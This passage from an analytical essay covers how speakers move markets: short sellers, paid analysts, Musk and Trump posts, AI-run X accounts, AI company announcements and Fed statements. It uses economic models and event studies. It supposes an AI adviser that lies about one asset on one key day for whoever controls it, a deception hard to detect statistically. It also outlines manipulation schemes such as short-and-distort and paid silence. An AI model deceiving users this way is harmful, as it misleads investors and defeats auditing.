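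Other speakers are credible because of something besides their words. A central bank can back a promise with its power to buy assets, as the European Central Bank did in 2012. A speaker may also face a fine or a loss of standing for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* analyses this situation as a middle ground between talk that carries no penalty for lying and information that listeners can verify.

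An AI adviser usually has no money at risk in the trades it recommends, so its advice is closer to cheap talk than to a speculator's attack. That could make it more persuasive, because users may assume that an adviser with no position has no reason to mislead them. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener knows the speaker's bias and allows for it, which limits what the speaker can convey. But if the company or person controlling an AI adviser secretly held the asset it recommended, users would believe the recommendation as if it came from someone with nothing to gain.

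## How a speaker profits from influence without losing credibility

A speaker whose words move prices can profit by keeping a secret holding, trading before speaking, selling an endorsement, or threatening to speak and taking payment for staying silent.

### Three ways to gain

Andrew Left, the founder of Citron Research, became one of the world's best-known short sellers, investors who borrow shares, sell them, and hope to buy them back at a lower price. On 1 June 2026 a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted him of securities fraud on 13 of 17 counts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Andrew Left Found Guilty of Securities Fraud* (2026). Prosecutors said he had used tweets about dozens of companies to move their shares, and had earned more than $20 million from such trades between 2018 and 2023. In one case he called the streaming company Roku "uninvestible" and then claimed to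 be only watching the stock. Prosecutors said he made $700,000 that day from his bet against it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers*. Left disputes the verdict and has said he will appeal.

Prosecutors argued that Left had misled investors about his own positions and plans, according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* (August 2026). His disclaimer said that he might trade at any time, and prosecutors argued that he should have said he was going to. A lie of this kind is hard for investors to discover. They can check a gloomy forecast against Roku's later results, but those results don't show when the forecaster bought back his shares.

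A speaker can profit from influence without trading by selling endorsements. In the 1990s, analysts at investment banks published share recommendations on companies, including some that paid fees to their banks. *Manipulation and Information Acquisition* (Barbosa, 2008) cites press reports that fewer than 1 percent of analysts' recommendations were to sell. In 2003, ten leading banks agreed to a settlement that included $875 million in penalties and a requirement to separate research from deal-making. The buyer of an endorsement pays for the price move, so the speaker's fee depends much more on how many people will act on the endorsement than on whether they will benefit from it.

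A speaker can profit from a threat without carrying it out. Suppose a company is about to issue new shares, and a hostile statement would lower its share price by 5 percent for a month. Even if the managers know that the statement would be false and that the price would recover, they might rather pay the speaker than sell the new shares at a discount. If they pay, the speaker never makes a public statement that others could check later, and so keeps its credibility. The threat works only if the managers believe the speaker can move the price.

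### Why a lie can pass for an honest mistake

A speaker who trades on false statements or sells false endorsements may keep an audience despite leaving a record of bad advice. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) explains why. Even an honest adviser with inside knowledge is sometimes wrong, because the information is imperfect. The public therefore can't be sure whether a bad call was a lie or a mistake, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

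*Communication in Financial Markets with Several Informed Traders* (Klumpp, 2006) describes how such an opportunist can profit twice from one piece of good news. He first sells the asset short and announces that the news is bad. When the price falls, he buys back what he owes at a profit, then buys more and waits for the good news to come out. The scheme requires either a real chance that he is honest or repeated dealings in which he can build a reputation, because everybody would ignore a known opportunist who would speak only once.

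Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how slowly trust can fall. Suppose that the public gives a probability of 0.8 to the adviser being honest. An honest adviser reports her signal, which is right 70 percent of the time, and a dishonest one always reports the opposite. A wrong call then has a probability of 0.3 if she is honest and 0.7 if she isn't. After one wrong call, the probability that she is honest is:

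(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

If signals are right 95 percent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.17. An honest adviser with such good information would rarely be wrong, so a single bad call is strong evidence against her.

| Signals are right | Trust after one wrong call | Trust after two wrong calls |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 70% | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
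| 95% | 0.17 | 0.01 |

In this example one right call cancels one wrong call, so an adviser whose trust has dropped from 0.8 to 0.63 returns to 0.8 with her next right call. But poor information also limits what she can gain from a lie. If an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and trust is 0.8, a "buy" call raises its expected value from 0.50 to 0.62 when signals are right 70 percent of the time, and to 0.77 when they are right 95 percent of the time. A better-informed adviser can therefore move the price further with each lie, but she can tell fewer lies before she loses her credibility.

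A dishonest adviser does better by mixing lies with the truth, because if she always lied, people could learn to do the opposite of what she said. Mixing also makes her harder to catch. Suppose she reverses one signal in ten. If her signals are right 70 percent of the time, her calls are wrong 34 percent of the time instead of 30. An auditor who accepts a 5 percent risk of accusing an honest adviser would need more than 800 independent calls to have an 80 percent chance of catching her. If her signals were right 95 percent of the time, about 50 calls would be enough.

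A popular AI adviser that lied only about one asset, on the one day that mattered to whoever controlled it, would hardly change its overall error rate. It could make 800 market calls in minutes, while a newsletter writer might take years, so its dishonesty should be easier to detect if somebody collects the answers. But a thousand answers about the same share on the same day count as little more than one independent call.

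A speaker can also profit from influence without saying anything false. *Rumors* (Van Bommel, 2003) describes an informed investor who can't afford to buy much and spreads an imprecise rumour to a group of followers. Suppose a share costs $100 and she knows it is worth $104. She buys, then spreads the rumour that it is worth more than its price. If her followers know only that the value is somewhere between $100 and $120, they may bid the price up to $110. She knows this is too high and they don't, so she sells her shares to them at a profit, then sells short and gains again as the price falls back to $104. If the true value were $116, she would keep her shares instead.

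Vagueness lets a biased speaker stay honest in Crawford and Sobel's model, and in Van Bommel's it also helps the speaker profit. Her rumours are informative on average, and both she and her followers gain at the expense of uninformed traders who buy or sell for unrelated reasons. Her followers therefore have good reason to keep listening, even though she sometimes trades against them.

### Choosing the message and the trade together

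Alzahrani (2026), in *Say, Echo, Do*, works out what an informed institution should say if it can also trade. The title refers to what institutions state, what the media repeat, and what positions institutions actually take. The institution knows an asset's value *v*, measured as the difference from what the market expected, so good news is positive. It publishes a message *m* and buys an amount *x*, which is negative if it sells. The price is then:

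price = φ*m* + λ*x*

plus some noise in how the public receives the message. Here φ (phi) is credulity, meaning how far the price moves for each unit of the message, and λ (lambda) is price impact, meaning how far it moves for each unit the institution buys. Misreporting costs the institution (*k*/2)(*m* − *v*)², through legal risk or damage to its name. It chooses *m* and *x* to maximise:

*x*(*v* − φ*m* − λ*x*) − (*k*/2)(*m* − *v*)²

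The first part is its trading profit and the second is the cost of misreporting. For a given message, the best trade is *x* = (*v* − φ*m*)/(2λ). The institution buys if its message leaves the price below the true value, and sells if the message pushes the price above that value. Alzahrani shows that the best message is *m* = *v*(*a* − φ)/(*a* − φ²) and the best trade is *x* = *vk*(1 − φ)/(*a* − φ²), where *a* = 2λ*k*.

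Suppose λ = *k* = 1, so that *a* = 2, and there is one unit of good news. At φ = 0.6 the crowd reacts too little, so an honest message would leave the asset underpriced. The institution wants to buy, so it understates the news as 0.85 to keep the price down. It buys 0.24 units and gains 0.049 after the cost of misreporting, compared with 0.040 if it had told the truth.

Now suppose the media repeat the message until credulity doubles to 1.2. An honest message would make the asset too expensive, so the institution wants to sell. It exaggerates the news, with a message of 1.43, and sells 0.36 units. Its gain is 0.036, more than three times the 0.010 it would make by being honest. The institution's information and the cost of lying are the same in both cases, so repetition alone explains why it now exaggerates the news instead of understating it.

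In Alzahrani's model, φ doubles in this way if half of all articles are repeats. The repeats contain no new information, but the crowd reacts to each one as if it were new. Two friends make a similar mistake when they get the same tip from the same chatbot and each takes the other's answer as confirmation.

The model has four regimes for good news:

| Regime | When it applies | Message | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
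| Truth | φ = 1 | Accurate | None |
| Shading | φ below 1 and below *a* | Understates the news | Buys |
| False alarm | φ² below *a*, and *a* below φ, with φ below 1 | Presents good news as bad | Buys |
| Exaggeration | φ above 1 | Overstates the news | Sells |

All four require *a* to be greater than φ². Otherwise the speaker could always profit more by telling bigger lies and making bigger trades, and the model has no solution. For bad news, the messages and trades are reversed.

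The institution will raise a false alarm only if the penalty for lying, *k*, is small enough. If φ is 0.6 and λ is still 1, but *k* falls from 1 to 0.25, the best message is −0.71. The institution lowers the asset's price with this message, buys 0.71 units, and profits when the price recovers.

Alzahrani then derives a test that compares words with trades. If the institution trades optimally given its message, the later return on the asset equals λ*x* minus the effect of the noise in the message. It follows that:

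covariance of return and message = λ × (covariance of trade and message) − φ × (variance of the noise)

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to move in the same direction and negative when they tend to move in opposite directions. If an institution usually buys when its statements are gloomy and sells when they are cheerful, the right-hand side is negative, so the price tends to move opposite to what its statements suggest. An investor should bet against the statements and copy the trades. This holds for any rule the institution uses to choose its messages, so the investor doesn't have to work out what the institution is trying to do.

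However, the covariance test doesn't expose an institution that slightly distorts the truth, because such an institution talks and trades in the same direction. The test can also miss a speaker who sells endorsements or takes money for silence, since that speaker may not trade at all. To use the test, investors also need to see the speaker's positions, which often become public late or never.

Alzahrani tested these ideas only in 29 simulated markets built on the same assumptions as the theory. The correlation between an institution's words and trades separated false alarms from other events with a score of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It correctly indicated whether investors should follow or oppose a firm's words 85 percent of the time after five past events and 96 percent after forty. But once Alzahrani accounted for the tone of the repeated coverage, the institution's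 own words no longer predicted returns. The test can work when the theory's assumptions hold, but no one yet knows how well they describe real markets. Alzahrani also warns that when an institution's trades contradict its words, that is not evidence that anyone lied.

In the model, trust could also rise and fall in cycles. Suppose that after each round the crowd resets its credulity, φ, to the ratio of the true values to the institution's last messages. With λ = 1 and *k* = 0.9, an institution facing a φ of 0.6 sends messages equal to 0.83 times the true value. The true values were 1.2 times the messages, so the crowd raises φ to 1.2. The institution then exaggerates, sending messages equal to 1.67 times the true value. The true values are now only 0.6 times the messages, so the crowd lowers φ to 0.6 and the cycle starts again.

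If λ*k* is above 1, credulity settles at 1 and the institution tells the truth, provided φ starts close enough to 1. If λ*k* is between 5/6 and 1, credulity alternates between two levels, and below 5/6 the pattern becomes more complicated and perhaps chaotic. The crowd in this model looks only at the last round and doesn't consider how the speaker will respond to its new level of trust. Real investors remember more, so I take the cycles as a warning about naive learning rather than a forecast.

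### When reputation does discipline a speaker

A good objection is that a speaker with a valuable reputation has a lot to lose by lying. An adviser might earn $1 million a year from honest advice, or $3 million from a single lie, after which nobody listens to her again. If she values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, honesty is worth $10 million to her, so she tells the truth. If she values it at half, honesty is worth $2 million, so she lies.

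But this calculation assumes that everyone recognises the lie. If most people take it for a mistake and she loses only a fifth of her later income, the lie is worth $3 million now plus $7.2 million later, which is slightly more than honesty pays, even for the patient adviser. Reputation therefore deters lying best when speakers are patient, their information is precise, and the audience can soon check what they said. It does little to deter a speaker who is about to retire or who makes vague claims about the distant future.

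Gelsomini's *Public Disclosure by 'Small' Traders* reaches a similar conclusion about patience in a model of insiders who disclose their trades. If an insider gives little weight to future profits, other traders expect to be misled, so they ignore his disclosures and prices don't move. An obviously impatient speaker therefore does little harm, but one who seems more patient than he is can be dangerous. In the model, insiders who are less likely to have real information are also more likely to bluff, trading at random so that others think they know something.

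In Barbosa's model, investors can compare an announcement with evidence of their own. The speaker knows that this evidence will probably agree with his own information, so a false announcement is likely to move the price less than a true one. Occasional punishment also makes honesty more attractive. Even a manipulative speaker prefers well-informed investors and strict regulators, because they make his announcements more believable. But if regulators punish honest mistakes too harshly, he may stop speaking, and investors would lose a useful source of information.

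Klumpp shows that competition can have the same effect. If many informed traders all make announcements, no single one can move the price much, and together they bring it close to the true value. Each trader then does best by buying on good news and reporting it truthfully, which helps move the price in his favor. But nobody can believe his claims about how certain he is, because every buyer would like to sound certain. Competition would give investors little protection in a market where most of them relied on the same two or three AI advisers.

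Concern for reputation can distort advice. *Advisors and Asset Prices* (Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2007) presents a model in which well-meaning advisers inflate their forecasts to protect their standing, which can feed a bubble. Benabou and Laroque conclude that restrictions on insiders' trading may be necessary where people can't easily verify whether a speaker is truthful.

### Being right and being followed

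The discipline described so far depends on a speaker's reputation for accuracy, which errors gradually damage if people notice them. But the LIBRA crash suggested that a reputation for influence can survive errors as long as prices still move when the speaker speaks.

Suppose an adviser makes ten "buy" calls. The price jumps within an hour after nine of them, but only four of the ten assets are worth more a year later. From the same record, a long-term investor correctly concludes that the adviser is worse than a coin toss, while a trader who sells within the hour correctly concludes that the adviser is right nine times out of ten.

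The same split appears in the Alzahrani example in which credulity is 1.2. For each unit of the institution's message, the true value turns out to be 0.70, but the price first moves by 0.95, even after the institution's own selling. People who want to know what the asset is worth should learn to discount the message by 30 percent. Short-term traders have much less reason to discount it, so if they dominate the market, credulity may stay high even after everyone has learned that the speaker exaggerates.

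Influence can also protect a reputation for accuracy. *Financial Experts, Asset Prices and Reputation* (Rudiger and Vigier, 2013) models an expert who may be good or may know nothing. Each trader sees a private clue about which it is. While the expert's reputation is modest, traders act on these clues, and their trades reveal how good the expert is. Once the reputation is high enough, traders follow the expert's reports regardless of their own clues. The market then stops learning about the expert's ability, which the paper calls a "reputational cascade".

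During such a cascade, traders ignore their private information. An expert who knows nothing is safest then, and so publishes more. The cascade ends when one more report adds too little to what traders already believe about the asset. Traders then start using their private information again, and the price may crash without any news. In this model, the expert's reputation eventually suffers, but only after the effects of the bad advice have accumulated in the price.

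A reputation for influence can also weaken, because the short-term traders need somebody to sell to. If they all expect the price to fall back within an hour, each will try to sell a few minutes before the others, and the rise will become shorter and smaller. These traders never minded the speaker's bad forecasts, but they could then stop following him after a few statements that fail to move the price.

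## What posts by famous people and AI-run accounts do to prices

Economists usually measure the effect of a post with an event study, which compares what a price did around the post with what it would probably have done without it. These studies show that posts by some famous people move prices, mostly for minutes or days, but they provide much less evidence about why people bought.

### How an event study works

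Suppose a share usually moves 1.5 times as much as the whole market. Researchers estimate that figure from an earlier period, often 90 to 250 trading days long. If the market rises 1 percent on the day a celebrity praises the company, the share's expected return is 1.5 percent. If the share actually rises 4 percent, the remaining 2.5 percent is the abnormal return. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

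| Day | Market | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | +2.0% | +2.0% |
| 0 (the post) | +1.0% | +1.5% | +4.0% | +2.5% |
| 1 | −1.0% | −1.5% | −2.5% | −1.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | −1.2% | −1.2% |

The result depends heavily on the window, the days that researchers choose to count. On day 0 alone, the post seems to have added 2.5 percent. From day 0 to day 2, the cumulative abnormal return is only 0.3 percent, because the price has fallen almost all the way back. If the window starts a day earlier, the total is 2.3 percent, but 2 points of that came before the post. The celebrity may have been commenting on news that had already moved the share, or somebody may have known that the post was coming.

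The price move after a single post is weak evidence that the post had an effect. If a share's abnormal return typically varies by 3 percentage points from day to day, a move of 2.5 percent is ordinary. An average of 2.5 percent over 36 separate posts would be strong evidence, because random moves mostly cancel out and the average would typically be off by only half a point.

### Elon Musk on Dogecoin, Bitcoin and Tesla

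*The "Musk Effect" in cryptocurrency markets* (Ante, 2022) is an event study of 47 crypto-related posts and profile changes by Elon Musk, most of them about Dogecoin. Beyond its expected return, the coin Musk mentioned gained an average of 1.46 percent in the minute of the post, 1.50 percent in the next minute and 0.62 percent in the one after that. It gained little more in later minutes, but most of the gain remained two hours after the post.

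The average effect was significant for Dogecoin, which gained 2.2 percent in each of the first two minutes, but not for the 14 Bitcoin events. According to Ante, this is because Musk almost always praised Dogecoin, while his Bitcoin posts were sometimes negative, so the rises and falls cancelled out. Crypto experts judged four of the Bitcoin events negative and ten neutral or positive. After those ten, Bitcoin gained an average of 3.7 percent in two hours, but two events account for most of that. Bitcoin rose 16.9 percent after a post about Tesla having "diamond hands" (trader slang for refusing to sell) and 14.3 percent after Musk added "#bitcoin" to his profile. The other eight must have averaged only about 0.7 percent.

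The biggest Bitcoin events also contained information. When Musk changed his profile in January 2021, Tesla had already invested heavily in Bitcoin without telling the public, so buyers who took the change as a hint were right. His post that Tesla would stop accepting Bitcoin as payment announced a large company's decision, and Bitcoin lost 11.9 percent in two hours. The Dogecoin posts are better evidence of Musk's influence apart from any information he reveals, because a joke about Dogecoin gives little information about its value. Dogecoin had typically risen by about 2 percent in the six hours before Musk posted, so he may often have been reacting to a rise already under way, but that can't easily explain a jump in the same minute as the post.

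Cunha, Lobão and Alves (2025), in *Social Media, Market Regulation and CEO Influence*, looked for a similar effect in Tesla's shares between 2012 and 2021. From Musk's 943 posts about Tesla, they selected 33 that had no other Tesla post within five days, and concluded that his posts did not significantly affect the share price. Over the five trading days starting with the post, abnormal returns were statistically significant for 6 of the 33 posts, when chance alone would produce about three. On the day of the post, however, they were significant for 15, with 11 rises and 4 falls.

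Fifteen is too many to attribute to chance, so the conclusion seems too strong. Tesla's shares often moved unusually on the days Musk posted, though perhaps because he was passing on company news. Cunha and colleagues also compared all 621 days with Tesla posts to the days without any, and found no significant difference in how often abnormal returns occurred. That comparison deserves little weight, because the paper puts the chance of an abnormal return on a day without posts at 25 percent, while its own count is 202 such days out of 2,420, or 8 percent.

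Choosing isolated posts also leaves out the ones that Musk sent in bursts around big news. The 33 posts don't include his 2018 posts about taking Tesla private, although Tesla's shares rose by about 6 percent and the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged him with fraud over the posts.

These results may differ because Musk can move a joke coin but not a large company, or because Ante used prices by the minute while Cunha and colleagues used daily prices. A 2 percent jump that lasts an hour is obvious in minute-by-minute prices but can be missing from daily ones. Cunha and colleagues suggest that regulation matters too, because a listed company has to publish important facts through official channels, which leaves its chief executive less to reveal in a post.

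### Crypto influencers and a television stock-picker

Four accounting researchers studied about 36,000 tweets by 180 prominent crypto influencers, covering more than 1,600 crypto assets over two years ending in December 2022. According to Indiana University's Kelley School of Business, where three of them work, the average return was 1.83 percent on the first day. Prices then fell, and the average cumulative return by day 30 was −6.53 percent. The 30-day figure seems to exclude the first day's gain. If so, even someone who bought just before the tweet and held for a month would have lost about 5 percent on average.

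Crypto prices crashed in 2022, so part of the fall may be unrelated to the influencers. But the crash doesn't explain why returns were worse after tweets by self-described experts, and worse still after tweets by those with many followers. One of the researchers, Mark Piorkowski, said the only way to profit from the advice was to sell shortly after the tweet, which is often not practical. A short-term trader and a long-term investor would again draw opposite conclusions from the same record.

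Jim Cramer, host of the American television show *Mad Money*, is a useful comparison because researchers can measure his audience. In *Market Madness?*, Engelberg, Sasseville and Williams (2012) found that the shares he recommended jumped overnight, then lost those gains over the next few months. The pattern was strongest for small, rarely traded shares. The jump was also larger when more high-income viewers were watching. The quality of Cramer's research presumably didn't depend on who was watching, so this is good evidence that the size and wealth of an audience affect the jump independently of that quality.

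European regulators have studied the overall mood on social media more than posts by individuals. *Social media sentiment and retail trading behaviour*, published in October 2026 by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, found that small investors made gains and sold more than they bought when the mood was positive. When opinions diverged, they made losses and bought more than they sold. ESMA suggests that investors may be locking in gains too early. This differs from a crowd buying whatever people praise, although the analysis does not follow any one person's posts. A 2024 ESMA analysis found that social media sentiment affected share returns only temporarily, according to Finadium's *ESMA TRV examines social media risks to equity prices*.

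### President Trump's posts

*Heroes, just for one day* (Machus, Mestel and Theissen, 2021) studied 99 cases between late 2016 and July 2019 in which Donald Trump tweeted about a listed company. On the day of the tweet, trading in the company's shares increased, and their price rose after praise and fell after criticism. The price moves then reversed. Returns, trading and media attention were also unusual in the days before the tweet, which suggests that Trump was often commenting on news that investors already knew.

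The tweets still had some effect of their own. Machus and colleagues had minute-by-minute prices for 29 tweets sent while markets were open, and found abnormal returns in the minute of the tweet and shortly afterwards. Earlier studies they cite had mixed results. A study of 15 tweets found price moves in the expected direction, a study of 58 found no significant effect, and a study of 48 found stronger effects before Trump took office than after.

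The effect of Trump's posts seems to have faded in his second term as well. A few posts announcing an end to some tariffs clearly moved markets in April and May 2025, according to The Spectator Australia's *Trump's posts aren't alpha* (2026). After that, his posts about trade negotiations either had no effect or were followed by moves in the opposite direction. The early reactions are also weak evidence of the kind of influence seen with LIBRA, because a president who announces the end of a tariff is giving investors real news about his own policy.

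*Jawboning the Fed* (2026) found a similar pattern when US administrations pressed the Federal Reserve for easier monetary policy. Between 1988 and 2025, markets reacted more to this pressure outside Trump's presidencies, when it was rarer. Investors may react less to constant pressure, or they may have thought that Trump's threats were less credible or that the Fed was less likely to give in. If frequency is the cause, a speaker can lose a reputation for moving markets by speaking too often.

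*Presidential Communication and Stock Market Reactions* (Wuthisatian, 2026) reports stronger results for 40 presidential statements after the November 2024 election. Positive statements preceded an average three-day abnormal return of 0.97 percent, and negative ones a return of −1.23 percent. Prices recovered most of the fall after negative statements, rising 1.05 percent over the following days. But between 93 and 100 percent of the events went in the expected direction, and even a real effect should have more exceptions, because markets often move by 1 percent in three days for unrelated reasons. I suspect the market's reaction influenced which statements were included in the sample or how they were labelled.

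### Why famous posts give inflated results

Suppose a president writes 1,000 posts about companies and none of them affects the share price. The shares still have abnormal returns on those days by chance, with a typical size of 3 percent. A researcher who picks the ten posts followed by the biggest rises will find an average abnormal return of about 8 percent. Journalists and traders make this selection all the time without meaning to, because people remember the posts that came before a big move.

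In August 2025, Trump wrote that American Eagle's jeans were "flying off the shelves", and the clothing company's shares rose 20 percent. Straight Arrow's *The market largely ignores Trump's posts. These are the exceptions* reports this alongside an analysis by the bank JPMorgan, which found that most of his posts were not relevant to investors. The American Eagle post probably moved the shares, but it is a poor guide to what the next post will do.

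A related mistake is to start with the price moves and then look for causes. *PoliFi Tokens and the Trump Effect* (2025) used an algorithm to find sudden changes in the prices of the Trump and Melania meme coins, then matched them with events on the same days. The matches include tariff announcements and a dinner for large holders of the Trump coin, which plausibly affected the prices, but also the memorial service for the activist Charlie Kirk. Because Trump is in the news every day, almost any date will have a match.

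The same problem affects claims that insiders trade before Trump posts. The Conversation's *The market moves before Trump posts* counted 1,341 posts in 73 days and found 15 events with unusual trading around them, in some cases before the post. Some of those traders may have known what was coming, but the timing alone is weak evidence, because at about 18 posts a day nearly any burst of trading will happen shortly before a post. The evidence is stronger if the trades were large, in the right direction, and in the one market the post then moved.

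Researchers can avoid most of this by deciding which posts to include before they look at prices. Machus and colleagues did so by searching all of Trump's tweets for company names, and the influencer study by using tens of thousands of tweets. Both found small effects that reversed, probably in part because they chose posts this way.

### What prices reveal about the buyers

People might buy after a post because it told them something new, because it drew their attention to an asset they had never considered, because they trusted the speaker, or because they expected others to buy. Only the last is the coordination motive. Event studies don't measure these motives directly, but price reversals, trading volume and the speaker's expertise each offer some clues.

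If a post contains real news, the price should stay near its new level. A reversal therefore suggests that the post contained little news, and reversals are the best evidence that Trump's tweets about companies and the influencers' tips gave investors little information. But attention, misplaced trust and coordination can all produce the same rise and fall, so a reversal doesn't show what moved the price. The absence of a reversal is also hard to interpret for a coin with no fundamental value, because its price has no particular level to return to.

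Heavy trading after a post shows that people noticed it and that they disagreed, or at least had different plans. If everyone had drawn the same conclusion, the price could have jumped with very few trades. A sceptic who bought LIBRA to resell it within the hour would have added to the volume both when she bought and when she sold. Records of how long each buyer held the asset would help to identify people like her, though a trusting buyer who panics may also sell quickly.

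When a speaker lacks expertise, new information is a less likely explanation for a price move that follows their comments. The results for crypto influencers fit an audience that wrongly trusts self-described experts. They also fit an audience of sceptics who buy because they expect trusting followers to push the price up, and who would be most eager to buy when the influencer has many such followers. The *Mad Money* result is ambiguous in the same way, because a larger audience means that more people learn about the share and also gives everyone else a better reason to expect its price to rise.

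One field experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of other people's behaviour. In *An Experimental Study of Cryptocurrency Market Dynamics* (2018), researchers made small trades in many coins and compared what happened next with control periods. Other traders tended to follow, but the effect was so small that the researchers needed a large sample to detect it. No famous person was involved, and the researchers were not trading on news about the coins. The traders who followed may still have thought the buyer knew something, so the experiment doesn't separate copying a supposed expert from joining a crowd.

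Researchers could test the coordination motive more cleanly by sending the same recommendation to two groups and telling only one of them that 100,000 other people had received it. Attention and trust in the speaker would be about the same in both groups, so any extra buying by the informed group would mostly come from the belief that others would buy. Some people might also trust a speaker more for having a large audience, so the researchers would need to ask about that. None of these studies of real markets did anything like this. They show that well-known speakers can move prices, but the evidence for the coordination motive still comes mainly from the laboratory.

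### Accounts that an AI runs

Truth Terminal and aixbt are accounts on X whose posts come from AI systems. These accounts are the closest thing so far to an AI with a public reputation for moving prices, because their posts are public, unlike a chatbot's answers.

Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, created Truth Terminal in 2024. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin, according to a TechCrunch article cited in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026). In October 2024 an anonymous person launched a meme coin called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, and Truth Terminal promoted it to an audience that grew to roughly 200,000 followers. Within weeks all GOAT coins together were worth more than $1 billion. The second account, aixbt, which comments on crypto tokens for several hundred thousand followers, appeared soon afterwards.

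GOAT is a single case, and it became famous because its price rose. Buyers may have responded to the bot's posts, Andreessen's name, or the many news stories about an AI getting rich. Some surely bought because the price was already climbing. Nobody can tell how much of the rise Truth Terminal caused without knowing what would have happened to a similar coin that it ignored.

No sound event study of either account seems to exist. For now, the claim that these accounts move prices rests on anecdotes, and there is no good estimate of how large or lasting the effect is. A good study would need the exact time of every post, including those about tokens that later fell, and prices by the minute. It would also need a comparison group of tokens that people were discussing just as much but that the account didn't mention. The comparison group matters most for aixbt, which picks up on what people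 on X are already talking about. A token might therefore rise before and after an aixbt post even if nobody read the post, much as Dogecoin was often already rising before Musk wrote about it.

In March 2025 somebody used two messages to steal about $100,000 in the cryptocurrency ether from aixbt's wallet, according to a report cited in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025). The account's developer said that the thief had broken into its control panel and had not tricked the model in public. The theft isn't evidence about aixbt's effect on prices, but it does show that followers of such an account may not know who is posting. A thief with that kind of access might have been able to buy a token, recommend it in aixbt's name, and sell it to the account's followers, which could bring in more than the wallet held if the audience were large enough.

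### When AI companies make announcements

There is much more evidence that announcements by AI companies move other firms' shares, but in those cases investors react to the companies' news, not to an AI's advice.

In early February 2026, software shares fell sharply after Anthropic released plug-ins that let its Claude Cowork tool handle legal, sales and other office work. Thomson Reuters shares fell 18 percent in a day, and an index of American software and services companies lost $830 billion in value, according to ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that a large fund of software shares dropped 12 percent in four trading sessions, then partly rebounded on the Friday. The rebound may mean investors had overreacted, but it doesn't show that the announcement contained no information.

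Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares the market's reactions to two Chinese AI models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3:

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |

DeepSeek had reported very low training costs, which suggested that demand for Nvidia's chips might fall. Kimi K3 cost about as much to use as other leading models, and the shares that fell most were those of two Chinese AI companies that competed with it directly. This pattern suggests that investors were considering each firm's business, not just selling anything connected with AI. But the figures are raw price changes, not adjusted for the wider market, and the July window also included a broader fall in chip shares and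 renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga therefore does not treat the figures as estimates of the releases' effects.

These dramatic falls may also give a misleading picture of how markets usually react. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) looked at 29 releases by five leading AI developers, including many that made no financial headlines. In the days around a release, the shares most closely tied to AI use did better on average than those least closely tied to it.

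*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) attempted an event study of Anthropic's early 2026 announcements, including its claims that AI could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use. The study covered 31 firms and set the main event on 24 February. Eight companies that sell services for old computer systems, such as IBM and Accenture, had an average abnormal return of −6.4 percent from 23 to 25 February, but only −0.9 percent if the window starts on 24 February. About 5.5 points of the fall therefore came on 23 February, before the event, although the paper treats its result as stable across windows.

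A plausible reason is that CNBC had covered the story on 23 February. But an essay by the research firm Citrini was also spreading that week. It imagined AI destroying the business of many established companies, and Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk* (2026) reported that it sent markets tumbling. Citrini had been careful to call it a scenario and not a forecast, according to the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*. An investor who learned nothing from the essay could still have sold because she expected its many readers to sell. Others may have been persuaded by its argument or reacting to Anthropic, and the three motives can't be separated using daily share prices.

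## How central banks and rating agencies move markets by speaking

Central banks are easier to study than celebrities or AI companies, because they speak at times investors know in advance and mostly about something they control. Rating agencies control very little, but laws and contracts have attached consequences to their opinions.

### Words about future interest rates

The US Federal Reserve steers only the interest rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. But the yield on a two-year government bond, meaning the yearly return to someone who buys it today and keeps it, is roughly the average overnight rate investors expect over those two years. If they expect 1 percent this year and 2 percent next year, the yield is about 1.5 percent. If a Fed statement makes them expect 2.5 percent next year instead, the yield rises at once to about 1.75 percent. The price of a bond that will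 pay $100 in two years then drops from $97.07 to $96.59, although the Fed hasn't changed any rate.

On 28 January 2004 the Fed left its interest rate unchanged, as everyone had expected. But in its statement it replaced a phrase about keeping rates low for "a considerable period" with one saying it could be "patient" about raising them. Within half an hour, two-year yields rose by 0.20 percentage points and five-year yields by 0.25. In fourteen years of data, Gürkaynak, Sack and Swanson (2005) found no bigger reaction in those yields to any Fed announcement. Their paper, *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, compares the Fed's decisions with its statements. It is separate from the laboratory study of messages and observed actions that has the same title.

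"Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?" covers 138 Federal Reserve announcements between 1990 and 2004 and measures prices from ten minutes before each one to twenty minutes after. The window is short because the Fed often reacts to the same news as investors. On 4 September 1992, a weak jobs report came out at 8:30 a.m., and the Fed cut its rate a few hours later. Daily prices make the cut look like a surprise of 0.22 percentage points. In the half-hour window the surprise is zero, because traders had already worked out what the Fed would do.

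The researchers measured surprises using futures, contracts whose prices show the interest rate that traders expect. They separated surprises about today's rate from surprises about the path of rates over the next year when today's rate is no surprise. The table gives the average effect of a one-point surprise of each kind, scaled so that each moves the rate expected a year ahead by 0.55 points.

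| | Surprise about today's rate | Surprise about the future path |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year yield | +0.48 points | +0.41 points |
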